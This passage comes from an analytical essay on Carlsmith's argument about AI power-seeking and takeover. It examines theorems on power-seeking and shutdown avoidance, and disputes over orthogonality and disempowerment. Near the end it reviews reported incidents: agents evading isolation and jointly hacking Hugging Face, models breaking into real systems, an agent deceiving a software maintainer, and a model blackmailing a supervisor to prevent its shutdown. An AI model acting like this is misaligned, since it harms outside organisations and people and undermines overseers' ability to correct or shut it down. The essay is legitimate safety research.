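Several people had made similar points before Carlsmith revised his account. In a note added to *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, he names Garfinkel, Gallow, Thorstad, Crawford and Barnett. He says he already had an AI system's weighing of costs and benefits in mind when he wrote the report, but that their criticism and other work made its importance clearer to him.

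Readers of the post disagreed about whether takeover would be worthwhile for a misaligned AI system. One argued that violent takeover has serious drawbacks even for an agent that shares none of our values, because wars are wasteful, plots leak, and other AI systems would have their own reasons to resist. An AI system that wanted paperclips could instead campaign for the right to own its labour, then sell its services and buy a huge number of paperclips. This reader added that even an easy takeover would not be worth it if peaceful trade would bring in one more paperclip.

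Another reader expected such systems to place almost no value on the best peaceful alternative, because their values would hardly overlap with ours. This reader thought that attempts to steer them towards harmless plans would produce plans that looked harmless while strengthening the system's position. A further reply was that lawful takeovers deserve attention too, since AI systems might gain control through persuasion or by bribing politicians to change the law.

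The reader who expects trade thinks S in the formula will be high, and the pessimist thinks it will be close to zero. They could agree on every definition in Carlsmith's report and still disagree about S, because it depends on what AI systems turn out to want and what they can gain by cooperating.

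## What theorems about power-seeking prove from their definitions

Informal arguments have left many sceptics unconvinced, and Thorstad thinks this is why a growing number of researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI systems will seek power. But observations can't refute a theorem, just as they can't refute a sentence that is true by definition. The factual question is therefore whether AI systems fit the theorem's definitions and assumptions.

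### Power as average success

The best-known theorems are in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which studies an agent in a Markov decision process. The process consists of a set of states (situations the agent can be in) and the actions available in each. The next state depends only on the current state and the chosen action, sometimes with an element of chance. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and an optimal agent always acts to collect as much reward as possible.

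Turner and colleagues treat power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, with each reward function standing for one goal. They define the power of a state as

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

where:

- *s* is the state whose power we want to know;
- R is a reward function, and R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*;
- E is the average over a probability distribution of reward functions, which specifies the goals the agent might have and how likely each one is;
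- γ (gamma) is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1, and a reward *t* steps away counts for γ^*t* of its face value, so an agent with γ close to 1 is very patient;
- V\*(*s*, γ) is the total discounted reward the agent would collect if it started in *s* and acted optimally for R.

The definition subtracts R(*s*) because the agent gets that reward for being in its current state, which involves no control over the future. The fraction at the front turns a total into an average per step. If an agent gets a reward of 1 at every later step, its discounted total is γ + γ² + γ³ and so on, which adds up to γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying that by (1 − γ)/γ gives 1.

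Turner and colleagues prove that states with more options tend to have more power and that, under certain conditions, actions that keep more options open tend to be optimal. One state has more options than another if its possible futures include a copy of all the other's, after some relabelling of states. "Tend to" means that, across all the ways of shuffling any reward function's values among the states, the state with more options has more power at least as often as it has less. Likewise, the action that keeps more options open is optimal at least as often as the other action.

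A further theorem covers agents that maximize their long-run average reward. These agents tend to end up in whichever part of the environment has more states, or cycles of states, that they could stay in indefinitely. An agent that has been shut down can't reach any other state, so these agents tend to avoid shutdown.

### A small example

Suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or stay on and settle permanently into moving boxes, playing chess or painting. Its reward depends only on which of these four outcomes it ends up in, and we choose each outcome's reward independently and uniformly at random between 0 and 1.

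The highest of *n* such random numbers is *n*/(*n* + 1) on average. The agent's best available reward therefore averages 3/4 if it stays on and 1/2 if it shuts down, and the definition takes these averages as the power of the two positions. Each of the four outcomes is equally likely to have the highest reward, and three of them require staying on, so staying on is optimal for 3/4 of reward draws. This fraction is a different quantity from the power of staying on, and the two are equal only because there is a single way to be off.

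The second figure doesn't depend on uniform draws. If the four rewards are 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, there are 24 ways to assign them. Shutdown gets the 0.9 in six of these, and staying on is optimal in the other 18. Turner and colleagues originally proved only that at least half of the assignments make avoiding shutdown optimal in a toy environment like this one. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) raised this to at least three-quarters. They add that in Pac-Man, perhaps only one in a million reward functions of this kind would make it best to die immediately.

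Turner and colleagues show that, even in their model, a definition that makes power useful does not guarantee that optimal agents seek it. Their counter-example works like a choice between two railway stations. The farther station has trains to all three towns a traveller might want to visit, while the nearer one has trains to only two of them. With random rewards, the farther station has a power of 3/4 and the nearer one 2/3. But the traveller knows which town she wants before she leaves home, and two times out of three the nearer station will get her there, so going to the more powerful station is optimal only a third of the time.

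The theorems therefore required nontrivial proofs. They also support Carlsmith's reply to the objection that AI systems won't share our evolved instincts, since the agents in these proofs have no instincts and their tendency to seek power comes from the structure of the environment.

### Counting sheep

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) asks what would happen if designers replaced the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states he calls Dreamland. An agent can move freely around Dreamland but can never leave, and it can only do innocuous things there, such as counting sheep.

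If Dreamland has nine states, the agent in the example can settle in twelve places, only three of them outside Dreamland, so staying out is now optimal for just 1/4 of reward draws. The expected best reward inside is 9/10, so by Turner and colleagues' definition the agent *gains* power by entering Dreamland and staying there for ever.

| The alternative to staying on | Expected best reward if it stays on | Expected best reward otherwise | Share of draws that favour staying on |
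|---|---|---|---|
| One shutdown state | 3/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Nine Dreamland states, each with its own random reward | 3/4 | 9/10 | 1/4 |
| Nine Dreamland states that all share one random reward | 3/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

The mathematics is correct in every row. The rows differ in how the modeller divides the world into states and in whether the agent cares about the differences between those states, and the theorems do not determine either.

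Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If most agents would enter Dreamland, designers could remove the danger by telling their systems about it. He calls this a problem of *threat durability*, since a threat with an easy technical fix is not very serious. If instead a sophisticated agent would realise that one sheep is much like another, then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do, and we can't infer much from shutdown being only one state.

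The second half of the dilemma is more convincing. Nobody should rely on Dreamland as an off switch, because a system that wants to move boxes gains nothing from counting sheep, however many sheep there are. But this also suggests a better argument for expecting systems to avoid shutdown, since nearly every job a company wants done requires the system to be running. That argument depends on facts about jobs and on whether developers can also train systems to accept being switched off, rather than on counting states.

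### Power for what?

Thorstad calls another of his objections *premise shifting*. Even if the theorems established that AI systems will resist shutdown, this wouldn't show that any system will try to disempower humanity. It would mainly help someone who already believes that some will try, because it answers the suggestion that we could turn them off. It would support Carlsmith's premise 5 and, because resisting shutdown is a way of keeping power, give some support to premise 3. Most of premise 4 would remain open, since a machine that only resists shutdown may do very little damage.

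Turner and colleagues also conjecture that very patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They present this as an extrapolation and acknowledge that they don't yet formally understand if, when or why power-seeking in their sense disempowers others. One possible argument for the connection is that an agent needs resources to keep its options open. Thorstad cites Dmitri Gallow's reply that disempowering humans might instead reduce an agent's options, for instance by leaving it with fewer others to interact with.

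The gap is wider than it first appears because the definition measures how well an agent can achieve its own goals, whatever they are. Thorstad points out that an agent seeks power in this sense when it puts itself in the best position to save the whales. If the only goal in the distribution is to be switched off, the off state has the most power, as Turner and colleagues note, so an agent could seek power by shutting itself down.

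The philosopher Christian Tarsney, who also reviewed Carlsmith's report, gives a friendlier example in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. Some friends ordering a pizza all like mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so deferential that if any of them suggested something else, the others would go along with it. Each friend therefore has absolute power over the toppings without taking any power from the others. Tarsney thinks power becomes at least partly a contest when agents want different things and won't give way. That seems right, but he leaves it to future work to establish when this happens. Anyone who infers human disempowerment from the theorems without arguing that humans and AIs would be in such a contest is equivocating on "power".

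### Shuffled values

Thorstad's objection from *motivational inertness* is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. He imagines a choice between helping an old lady across the street, robbing her, blackmailing her and murdering her, which he values at 1, −100, −150 and −500. If we shuffle these numbers among the four actions, helping her comes out best in only a quarter of the arrangements. Adding more crimes to the list would make that fraction smaller, but it wouldn't make Thorstad any more likely to harm her.

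The shuffles would matter if they described agents that developers could easily have built by mistake. Thorstad replies that we can't use the model to determine whether they describe such agents, because it includes neither training nor learning. In his 2024 paper he makes a similar complaint about "designer neutrality". If a theorem assumes nothing about what designers do, we learn from it at most that they should use some judgement.

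Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this. They say that one should expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking if one has no prior information, but that we do have some, because designers usually try to specify good rewards. They also point out that some shuffles may be more likely than others in practice. They still worry that it may be hard to find a reward function that doesn't encourage the bad kind of power-seeking.

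The worry that a flawed reward will encourage power-seeking is reasonable, but counting how many shuffled rewards do so does little to support it. Flawed rewards are usually close to the intended ones. The boat that circled to collect points had a reward closely related to winning the race, not one assigned at random. Rewards like this might still encourage power-seeking more often than not, but to find out, we would have to look at the mistakes that training produces.

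Thorstad finds the same reliance on unstated choices in an older theorem by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, in which a superintelligent agent moves resources between regions of the universe. In their toy version, each region contains bits, and each bit set to 1 earns the agent points equal to the region's weight. The agent can destroy a 1 in one region to create a 1 in another. If the human region has a weight of 1 and its neighbour a weight of 2, each transfer out of the human region gains a point, so the agent takes every 1 from it. If the human region's weight is 3 instead, the agent takes 1s from the neighbour to benefit us.

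Whoever builds the model chooses the weights, so the proof can't show which of these outcomes will happen. Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer that the agent won't leave the human region alone in either case, and will probably fill it with things humans don't want. This concern is serious, but it depends on the further claim that the agent's preferences are mostly unrelated to ours.

### Tarsney's partial defence

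Tarsney thinks the idea that power is useful for most goals is partly right, and he tries to prove it with fewer assumptions. He replaces Markov decision processes with decision trees, in which an agent chooses between branches that lead, sometimes by chance, to a finite set of final outcomes. The agent maximises expected utility, the average value it places on the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. To represent our ignorance of its goals, he generates its utilities at random, subject to three conditions. No outcome gets special treatment, no pattern of utilities is ruled out in advance, and the agent isn't indifferent between all the outcomes.

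Tarsney defines an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. He proves that if one branch offers every lottery that another does, plus others, a random agent is more likely to choose the first branch. If the larger range extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, as it might for an agent with more of an all-purpose resource like money, the agent is virtually certain to choose the larger range and will even run a small risk to get it. If the larger range contains a relabelled copy of the smaller one, rather than the smaller one itself, the agent is at least as likely to choose the larger range, but may not be more likely to.

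The result about included options handles Dreamland better than shuffling does. Tarsney suggests that, with some idealisation, an agent that stays on can do nothing and get the same result as if it were off. In the small example, staying on then offers all four outcomes, while shutting down offers only one. The agent strictly prefers staying on for 3/4 of reward draws and is indifferent for the other 1/4. Tarsney's random agents settle ties at random, so the agent stays on with probability 3/4 + 1/8 = 7/8.

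Now suppose Dreamland has nine states again, but an agent that stays outside can also count sheep in all nine ways. It strictly prefers to stay out for 1/4 of draws and is indifferent for 3/4, so if it splits ties evenly, it stays out with probability 1/4 + 3/8 = 5/8. Adding more ways to count sheep weakens the tendency to stay out but can't reverse it. This result holds only if the agent keeps every option it would have had inside, which is seldom true of real choices.

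Tarsney admits this, since most choices close off some possibilities while opening others. He also proves that no complete ranking of situations by power could always predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are four outcomes. In one branch, the agent can eliminate any one outcome, leaving the other three with probability 1/3 each. In the other, it can raise any one outcome to probability 1/2, leaving the rest at 1/6 each.

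An agent that is happy with every outcome except one will choose to eliminate, because that guarantees it an outcome it is happy with, while the other branch gives it only a 5/6 chance of one. An agent that wants only one outcome will choose the other branch, where its chance of getting it is 1/2 instead of 1/3. Neither branch simply gives the agent more power, so we can't predict its choice without knowing something about its goals.

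The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected utility maximiser would prefer any other position, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney's results are therefore most useful for predicting the behaviour of systems that have a good chance of getting almost complete control. He thinks we may learn relatively little from the results if future systems operate among many other agents, where seizing power is risky and means giving up other good things. This fits Carlsmith's later view that the classic argument is simplest when takeover is very easy.

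Tarsney deliberately limits his defence. He gives no general estimate of how much more likely agents are to choose power, except in the case of near certainty. He sets aside agents that dislike seeking power for its own sake, though he suspects they would make little difference as long as we know nothing about agents' preferences. He also doesn't argue that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random.

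### From optimal agents to trained ones

In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner set out to extend the theory from optimal behaviour to the learned behaviour of real systems. In a paper with Tadepalli, he acknowledges that trained agents needn't be even approximately optimal. The two consider a much wider class of "retargetable" decision-makers, roughly those we could redirect towards different outcomes by changing a setting such as the reward function. They suggest that advanced reinforcement learning would usually produce power-seeking systems because it is retargetable in this way, but they call this speculation. The suggestion assumes that different rewards would instil correspondingly different goals, which is a claim about what training does.

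Turner has since become much more critical of his original approach. Richard Ngo had told him in an online discussion that thinking about optimal behaviour at all was misguided. Ngo argued that the optimal human for reproduction might be born knowing a vast amount, but this doesn't help predict what people do. Turner replied at the time that it was better to start with an idealised model and then ask which differences from reality mattered, as physicists do with spherical cows. He also pointed out that developers often use training methods that provably reach optimal behaviour eventually.

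He now says that Ngo was right. He regrets spending thousands of hours on power-seeking theorems under the mistaken idea that reinforcement learning produces systems that aim to maximise reward. He still finds the theorems interesting when they are applied to the goals a system represents internally and plans with, rather than to the reward function its developers wrote. To apply them this way, researchers would need to know whether a trained system has such goals and which ones its training made likely.

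Turner (2024) concludes in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* that there is too little evidence that future language models will pose an existential risk without someone specifically prompting them towards large-scale tasks. He is still concerned about people deliberately building agentic systems, and he thinks researchers can rely more on feedback from experiments.

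## Definitions in the remaining premises: capability, incentives, disempowerment and catastrophe

The disputes about misalignment, planning and power-seeking theorems mostly concern premises 3 and 4. Carlsmith's other four premises also contain terms that he defined or borrowed, so a critic could suspect that any of them is true by definition. We can test each one, as before, by looking for a coherent story in which it is false.

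### Premise 1: how advanced is "advanced"?

We can easily imagine premise 1 being false. Researchers might run out of ideas in the 2040s, so that the best engineers, hackers and strategists in 2070 are still human. Or someone might learn to build an APS system that costs far more to run than the people it would replace, so building one would be possible but not financially feasible.

The premise is therefore an empirical claim, though the evidence for it is sensitive to wording. Carlsmith reports that experts in 2017 gave a median chance of over 30% or over 50%, depending on the question's wording, that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2066. They gave only a 3% or 10% chance of the "full automation of labor" by then. He thinks these answers are too inconsistent to put much weight on the exact numbers.

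A critic might also worry that the definition of advanced capability makes part of premise 5 true. An APS system, by definition, outperforms the best humans at some tasks that "grant significant power in today's world". If such a system seeks power, it seems to follow from the definition that it will get some.

But a skill can bring less power over time without getting any worse. Reading and writing gave medieval clerks influence because few other people could do either, and universal schooling ended that advantage. A system that could out-hack anyone in 2021 might be helpless against the defences of 2060. Carlsmith accepts that social and technological change can alter which tasks bring power, and that a system's success depends on its opposition as well as its own abilities. He adds that outperforming the best individual workers doesn't imply outperforming the best human organisations,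 which may have well-behaved AI systems of their own. His definition requires only that a system outperform the best individuals, so APS systems would be serious contenders for power but wouldn't be guaranteed to win it.

This fits his stated aim of choosing a condition that is necessary for danger rather than sufficient. In a footnote, he considers the label "transformative AI", which would cover any AI progress that disempowered everyone. He rejects it as his threshold because he is trying to forecast such a transformation, which is "the result, not the cause".

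Others set a higher bar for capability. Dung, in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, starts from the claim that it is practically possible to build AI systems capable of disempowering humanity by 2100. His last step is that if AI is capable of disempowering humanity and tries to, it will succeed. This is close to true by definition, though a footballer who can score a penalty still misses some. The argument therefore relies openly on the claim that such systems are possible, which Dung supports by citing the speed of recent progress and the abilities of current systems.

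Combining the two approaches is risky, as it is with the loose and strict senses of "planner". A reader who accepts Carlsmith's 65% for premise 1 can't also treat success as nearly automatic, because the 65% includes futures in which no APS system is capable of disempowering humanity.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

Where Carlsmith lists tasks, many other writers use the word "intelligence". Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct what they call the standard argument as follows:

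1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means general intelligence (like ours but greater) in the first and instrumental intelligence (skill at finding means to an end) in the second.

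Müller and Cannon then try to repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, the second looks doubtful, because humans sometimes reconsider their goals on ethical grounds and a far more intelligent being should be able to do the same. If both are about instrumental intelligence, the first looks doubtful. A chess program plays superbly but is harmless because it has no information about anything beyond the board. To be dangerous, it would have to step back from the game and realise, for instance, that it can't win if someone turns it off. But an adult who steps back from a game with a small child may realise that winning isn't the point. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a machine that can realise that being turned off would stop it winning couldn't also question whether winning matters.

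Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine could have both thoughts without *agreeing* with both. Greater intelligence doesn't make anyone more likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. If a Go-playing system takes "better" to mean "leads to more wins at Go", then the claim that keeping a promise is better than breaking one is false for that system when both lead to the same number of wins. The more intelligent the system is, the more reliably it will reject that claim.

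Häggström applies the same reasoning to a system whose goal is to have as many paperclips as possible and which considers whether to care about ecosystems instead. It would judge the change by how many paperclips would result, so it would usually keep its goal. It might switch goals if a more powerful AI promised it a mountain of paperclips for switching and threatened to destroy its paperclips otherwise. All of this is instrumental reasoning, so he concludes that the argument needs only one kind of intelligence.

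His reply also relies on a definition. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why a paperclip maximiser couldn't recognise a worthier goal and adopt it, Häggström answered that such a system would never really have had the goal of maximising paperclips. If the term is used this way, it is almost true by definition that paperclip maximisers don't give up paperclips for something worthier. The argument then depends on whether anyone will build a system whose goals are that stable. Häggström admits to "a bit of circularity". He also concedes that most of his reasoning fails if there are objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn and must act on once it knows them. He doubts this, but his case for taking the risk seriously requires only that it might be false.

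So the standard argument can be made without equivocating, but its defenders need to explain why a reflective machine would keep a terrible goal. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* similarly objects that people defend a modest claim about what is possible in theory and then rely on a stronger one. Carlsmith is careful to note that Bostrom's orthogonality thesis covers only what is possible in principle, and that intelligence and goals could still be strongly correlated in practice.

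Carlsmith also says that very little in his report depends on the word "intelligence". That protects premise 1 from the charge of equivocation, but it doesn't answer Müller and Cannon's question, because a strategically aware system has the wide view of the world that Müller and Cannon have in mind. Premise 3 becomes less likely if such systems tend to improve their own objectives before anyone deploys them, and premise 6 becomes less likely if they do so only after taking over.

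### Premise 2: flammable tables

Carlsmith uses "incentives" in a slightly unusual way. If people will pay well for tables, and the cheapest way to make them is from flammable wood, he would say there are incentives to make *flammable* tables, even if customers would pay as much or more for tables that don't burn. Similarly, there can be strong incentives to build APS systems even if nobody wants a machine with strategic awareness, as long as people want the work done and APS systems are the cheapest way to do it.

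The definition of advanced capability makes part of premise 2 easy to accept. If a task gives significant power to whoever does it very well, someone will nearly always have a reason to automate it, and Carlsmith assumes that these incentives will be strong. Premise 2 still needs an argument that the machines doing the work will have to plan and understand power, or will end up doing so anyway.

He gives three reasons to expect this. Planning and strategic awareness seem useful for many jobs, such as running a business or a military campaign. Training broad planners and then adapting them might also be the most efficient way to get systems that learn new jobs from little data. These abilities might also emerge by accident, even in a system that developers trained only to predict text. Carlsmith puts the most weight on usefulness, and says he would be substantially comforted to learn that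 APS systems aren't uniquely useful.

A counter-case would be carpenters discovering a cheap wood that doesn't burn. The AI equivalent is a world that runs on specialised programs, and the possibility of such a world is Carlsmith's main reason for doubting premise 2. But a group of programs can itself count as an APS system. Carlsmith imagines replacing a chief executive with several programs. One predicts how a plan would affect earnings, another proposes plans, a third predicts whether human judges would find the plans legal and ethical, and a fourth divides them into tasks. Together they form a system that plans to raise the company's earnings, even though no single program has that goal.

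To refute premise 2, a sceptic who argues that companies will prefer specialised programs therefore also has to show that those programs won't together form a strategic planner, perhaps because people will keep making the decisions that connect them. Carlsmith thinks this human involvement could be a useful check, but he expects pressure to remove it as the humans become the slowest part of the process.

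Premise 2 also doesn't guarantee that anyone will build an APS system, because people sometimes resist strong incentives. Carlsmith thinks, for example, that they have avoided human cloning mainly for ethical rather than technical reasons. He also notes that someone might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, even without strong incentives.

### Premise 5: what humanity would lose

The trillion dollars in premise 4 measures damage, while premise 5 is about who holds power afterwards. Premise 5 could be false because bans and repairs left people in charge after terrible losses. It could also be false if AI systems seized one country but failed to take the rest, or ruled everywhere for thirty years before people regained control.

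People might also end up sharing power with systems they can't remove. Carlsmith suggests that a system could make so many back-up copies of itself that destroying them all would require something as drastic as shutting down the internet. This wouldn't yet be disempowerment, but he thinks it would already be dire, and possibly unstable, since a system with long-term goals would still have reasons to seek more power.

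To estimate how often damage would lead to disempowerment, we need evidence about how societies respond to danger. Carlsmith mentions that nuclear accidents contributed to large cuts in the use of nuclear power in countries like the United States, cuts that he thinks may have done more harm than good. He also mentions that climate change was still getting worse when he wrote, although scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896. These examples suggest opposite conclusions, and neither closely resembles a contest with a strategic opponent.

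The meaning of "disempowerment" is also unclear. Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, assumes that AI systems will gain great power and asks whether humans would lose theirs as a result. He distinguishes "power-to", the capacity to do things, from "power-over", the ability to get others to do things they otherwise wouldn't. A researcher who cures cancer may gain power-to by becoming rich, but her patients gain power-to as well.

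Instrumental convergence is a claim about power-to, since it concerns what helps agents reach their goals. Someone might argue that AI systems will gain power, that one side's gain in power is always the other side's loss, and that humans will therefore be disempowered. Bales points out that this argument equivocates, because the second step is plausible only for power-over, and in particular for the illegitimate kind he calls domination. (A good basketball coach has power over her players without disempowering them.)

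He thinks there are better arguments, but that they depend on facts about what AI systems will want and what they can do. The table sets out his three kinds of human disempowerment.

| Kind | What people lose | When AI power would most plausibly cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Domination | Freedom from illegitimate control by AI systems | AI systems can overpower people, still want their labour or fear their interference, and find force more effective than trade |
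| Incapacitation | The capacity to build good everyday lives | AI systems have such large, long-term goals that they take what people need or tightly restrict what people do |
| Disenfranchisement | Influence over the course of civilisation | AI systems' goals reach far enough that they want to direct civilisation themselves |

According to Bales, AI systems would dominate people only if they were in a "Goldilocks zone", strong enough to control people but not so strong that people are useless and harmless to them. He doesn't claim to know whether this zone exists. If it does, systems might pass through it, disempower humanity for a while, and then leave people alone once they no longer had a reason to interfere. That would be another counterexample to premise 5, which requires the loss of power to be permanent.

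On one reading, premise 5 nearly follows from the systems' capabilities. Some philosophers count the *ability* to control someone illegitimately as domination, even if nobody uses it, as with a slave whose master happens to be kind. Bales thinks humans would plausibly be dominated in this sense once very capable AI systems ran the army and the economy. He focuses on power that the systems actually exercise because he thinks that case needs more investigation. A critic could adopt the weaker reading and object that premise 5 is almost automatic, but anyone defending premise 6 would then have to explain why unused power is a catastrophe.

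Bales also describes a future in which AI systems control most of the Milky Way while humans live well and govern themselves on Earth. Humanity is disenfranchised, because it has no say in most of what civilisation does, but it is not incapacitated. Bales leaves it somewhat open whether this counts as disempowerment. A forecaster can decide either way, but if she counts it under premise 5, her estimate for premise 6 should take this relatively mild outcome into account.

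### Premise 6: control or value?

Ord defines an existential catastrophe in terms of "humanity's longterm potential". Carlsmith describes the loss of that potential as a drastic reduction in the value of the paths human civilisation could realistically take.

If "potential" means humanity's ability to determine its own future, then permanent disempowerment destroys it by definition. Premise 6 would then have a probability of 100%, which would raise Carlsmith's overall figure from 5.1% to 5.4%. But if "potential" means the value of the future, the premise combines a moral claim about what makes a future good with a factual claim about what the AI systems would do.

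As a counterexample to the second version, suppose AI systems take power against everyone's wishes but turn out to be conscious, wise and kind. Over the next million years, they create a civilisation full of excellent lives, including human ones. Humanity is permanently disempowered, yet the future may be about as good as the one people would have made for themselves.

Carlsmith clearly has value in mind. He says he isn't assuming that it is always good for humans to keep power, and he thinks sophisticated AI systems might have a just claim to political rights. He also quotes Ord, who says "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to, so a civilisation run by the right kind of AI systems might fulfil humanity's potential. Bostrom's definition, which Bales quotes, concerns the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life for "desirable development" and doesn't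 mention human control.

Carlsmith's word "realistically" also affects whether premise 6 is true. Ord mentions, but does not adopt, the idea that our potential is the value of the best future open to us. Carlsmith objects that wonderful futures remain "open" to a dictator or an AI system in the sense that either could choose them, just as Carlsmith could choose to jump out of a window. On this measure, even a brutal takeover would destroy little potential, because the AI systems could still decide to give everything back, and premise 6 would usually be false. Measuring potential by the future's expected value avoids this problem, but then learning that the universe is much smaller than we thought would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith leaves the issue unresolved.

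On the value reading, we need reasons to expect a good or bad future under AI rule. Carlsmith thinks we shouldn't be optimistic on the grounds that sufficiently intelligent systems will all come to pursue what is morally right. If developers build a system to *lose* at chess, he says, making it more intelligent won't lead it to see that it ought to win, or that it ought to reduce poverty instead. He takes other possibilities more seriously, such as the AI systems being partly aligned or having pleasant experiences.

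Even a perfectly moral AI might be bad for humans. Häggström recounts Bostrom's suggestion that if pleasure were the only thing of value, a superintelligent system would have strong moral reasons to turn all available matter, including human brains, into whatever produces the most pleasure. Everyone would die, but the future would be superb by that moral standard. Müller and Cannon similarly say that if human extinction were ethically best, calling it an existential "risk" would go against the spirit of the term.

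Premise 6 also depends on what would have happened otherwise. Thorstad lists several reasons philosophers might deny that a future without humanity would be catastrophic: our successors might be wiser and more numerous than us, our descendants might have suffered, or improving the lives of people who would otherwise never exist might not make the world better. The last two reduce the value of what humanity would lose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI-run future would be worth 10. If the human-run future would have been worth 100, disempowerment is a catastrophe. If it would have been worth only 12, little value is lost, even though humanity no longer controls its future.

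Carlsmith's 95% leaves only 5% for all these possibilities together. A reader who accepts his other figures but puts premise 6 at 50% would get a total of 2.7%. Carlsmith invites readers to substitute their own definition of existential catastrophe, so two people who agree about everything that will happen can still give very different figures for premise 6. He suggests that the probability of permanent human disempowerment by 2070 is less ambiguous than the figures for individual premises. It therefore makes sense to compare totals after premise 5, where his is 5.4%, and to argue about the value of the outcome separately.

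Requiring disempowerment to be permanent makes premise 5 harder to satisfy. It makes premise 6 easier to satisfy, because thirty years of AI rule might do little harm to the long-term future, while a permanent loss of power could do harm for much longer. An observer in 2070 could see that people had lost power but would have to predict whether the loss was permanent.

In discussing premise 6, Carlsmith also specifies that the disempowerment is "unintentional". He thinks sharing power with AI systems might eventually be the right choice, but he wants people to make it deliberately and knowingly. If catastrophe meant permanently losing control, an irreversible handover would qualify even if everyone had voted for it. If it means losing value, the lack of consent is mainly a reason to expect a bad outcome, since a future that people chose carefully is more likely to be good than one imposed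 by systems with faulty objectives. But people can choose badly, and the usurpers in the counter-case are kind even though they took power without permission.

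## Applying the definitions to recorded AI behaviour

In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), Rose Hadshar found no public example of misaligned power-seeking by an AI system. Faulty objectives were already common, and she cites a database of more than 70 cases of specification gaming, in which a system exploits a faulty objective as the circling boat did. If systems with faulty objectives sought power by definition, these cases would have been public examples of misaligned power-seeking.

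For power-seeking, she relied mostly on conceptual arguments and formal proofs. Her observational evidence was weaker. In early experiments, larger language models were more likely to express a desire to gain power and avoid shutdown, but expressing that desire isn't the same as acting on it. Several of the six researchers on existential risk from AI she interviewed told her that experiments were only a small part of their reasons for concern.

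Since then, AI developers and a British government institute have published accounts of AI systems breaking into other organisations' computers and trying to deceive strangers. To find out whether Carlsmith's terms fit these cases, we can ask four questions about each:

1. Was the behaviour unintended?
2. Did it come from problems with the system's objectives, rather than from a mistake or a faulty set-up?
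3. Was it an effort to gain or keep power?
4. Was it high-impact, with damage somewhere near $1 trillion?

Behaviour is misaligned power-seeking if the answer to each of the first three questions is yes. If the answer to the fourth is also yes, it is the kind that premise 4 requires. If some answers are no, the definitions can fail to apply, so showing that they do apply takes evidence.

### Four cases

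In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each a copy of a model working by itself for hours or days, and told each to break into a particular target through a particular weakness. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model.

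OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but many of them got around the restrictions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They gained administrator-level access to part of its systems and downloaded four private code repositories. The three investigators, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the agents wrote out as they worked.

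The attack led Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a contractor.

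In late July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. It deliberately gave them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent used several invented identities to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept harmful code, but the maintainer refused.

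The fourth case is a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic put 16 models from several developers into simulated situations where they needed to do something harmful to reach their goals. According to a summary reprinted as survey material in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), models that would normally refuse harmful requests sometimes turned to blackmail or corporate espionage, and at least some models from every major developer in the study behaved in similar ways. In one simulation, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a supervisor to prevent its own shutdown.

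The table gives one reading of the evidence. It splits up Anthropic's incidents because the three models behaved differently, and it includes the AISI runs in which nothing went wrong.

| Case | Unintended? | Due to objectives? | Seeking power? | High-impact? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack, about 700 agents | Yes | Largely | Yes, on a broad definition | No |
| Anthropic: Opus 4.7, four runs | Yes | Partly, since it recognised that the target was real and continued | Yes, on a broad definition | No |
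| Anthropic: Mythos 5, one run | Yes | Doubtful, since it had concluded that it was in a simulation | Yes, including a failed attempt to get money | No |
| Anthropic: research model, one run | Yes | Probably not, since it stopped when it concluded that the target was real | Yes, until it stopped | No |
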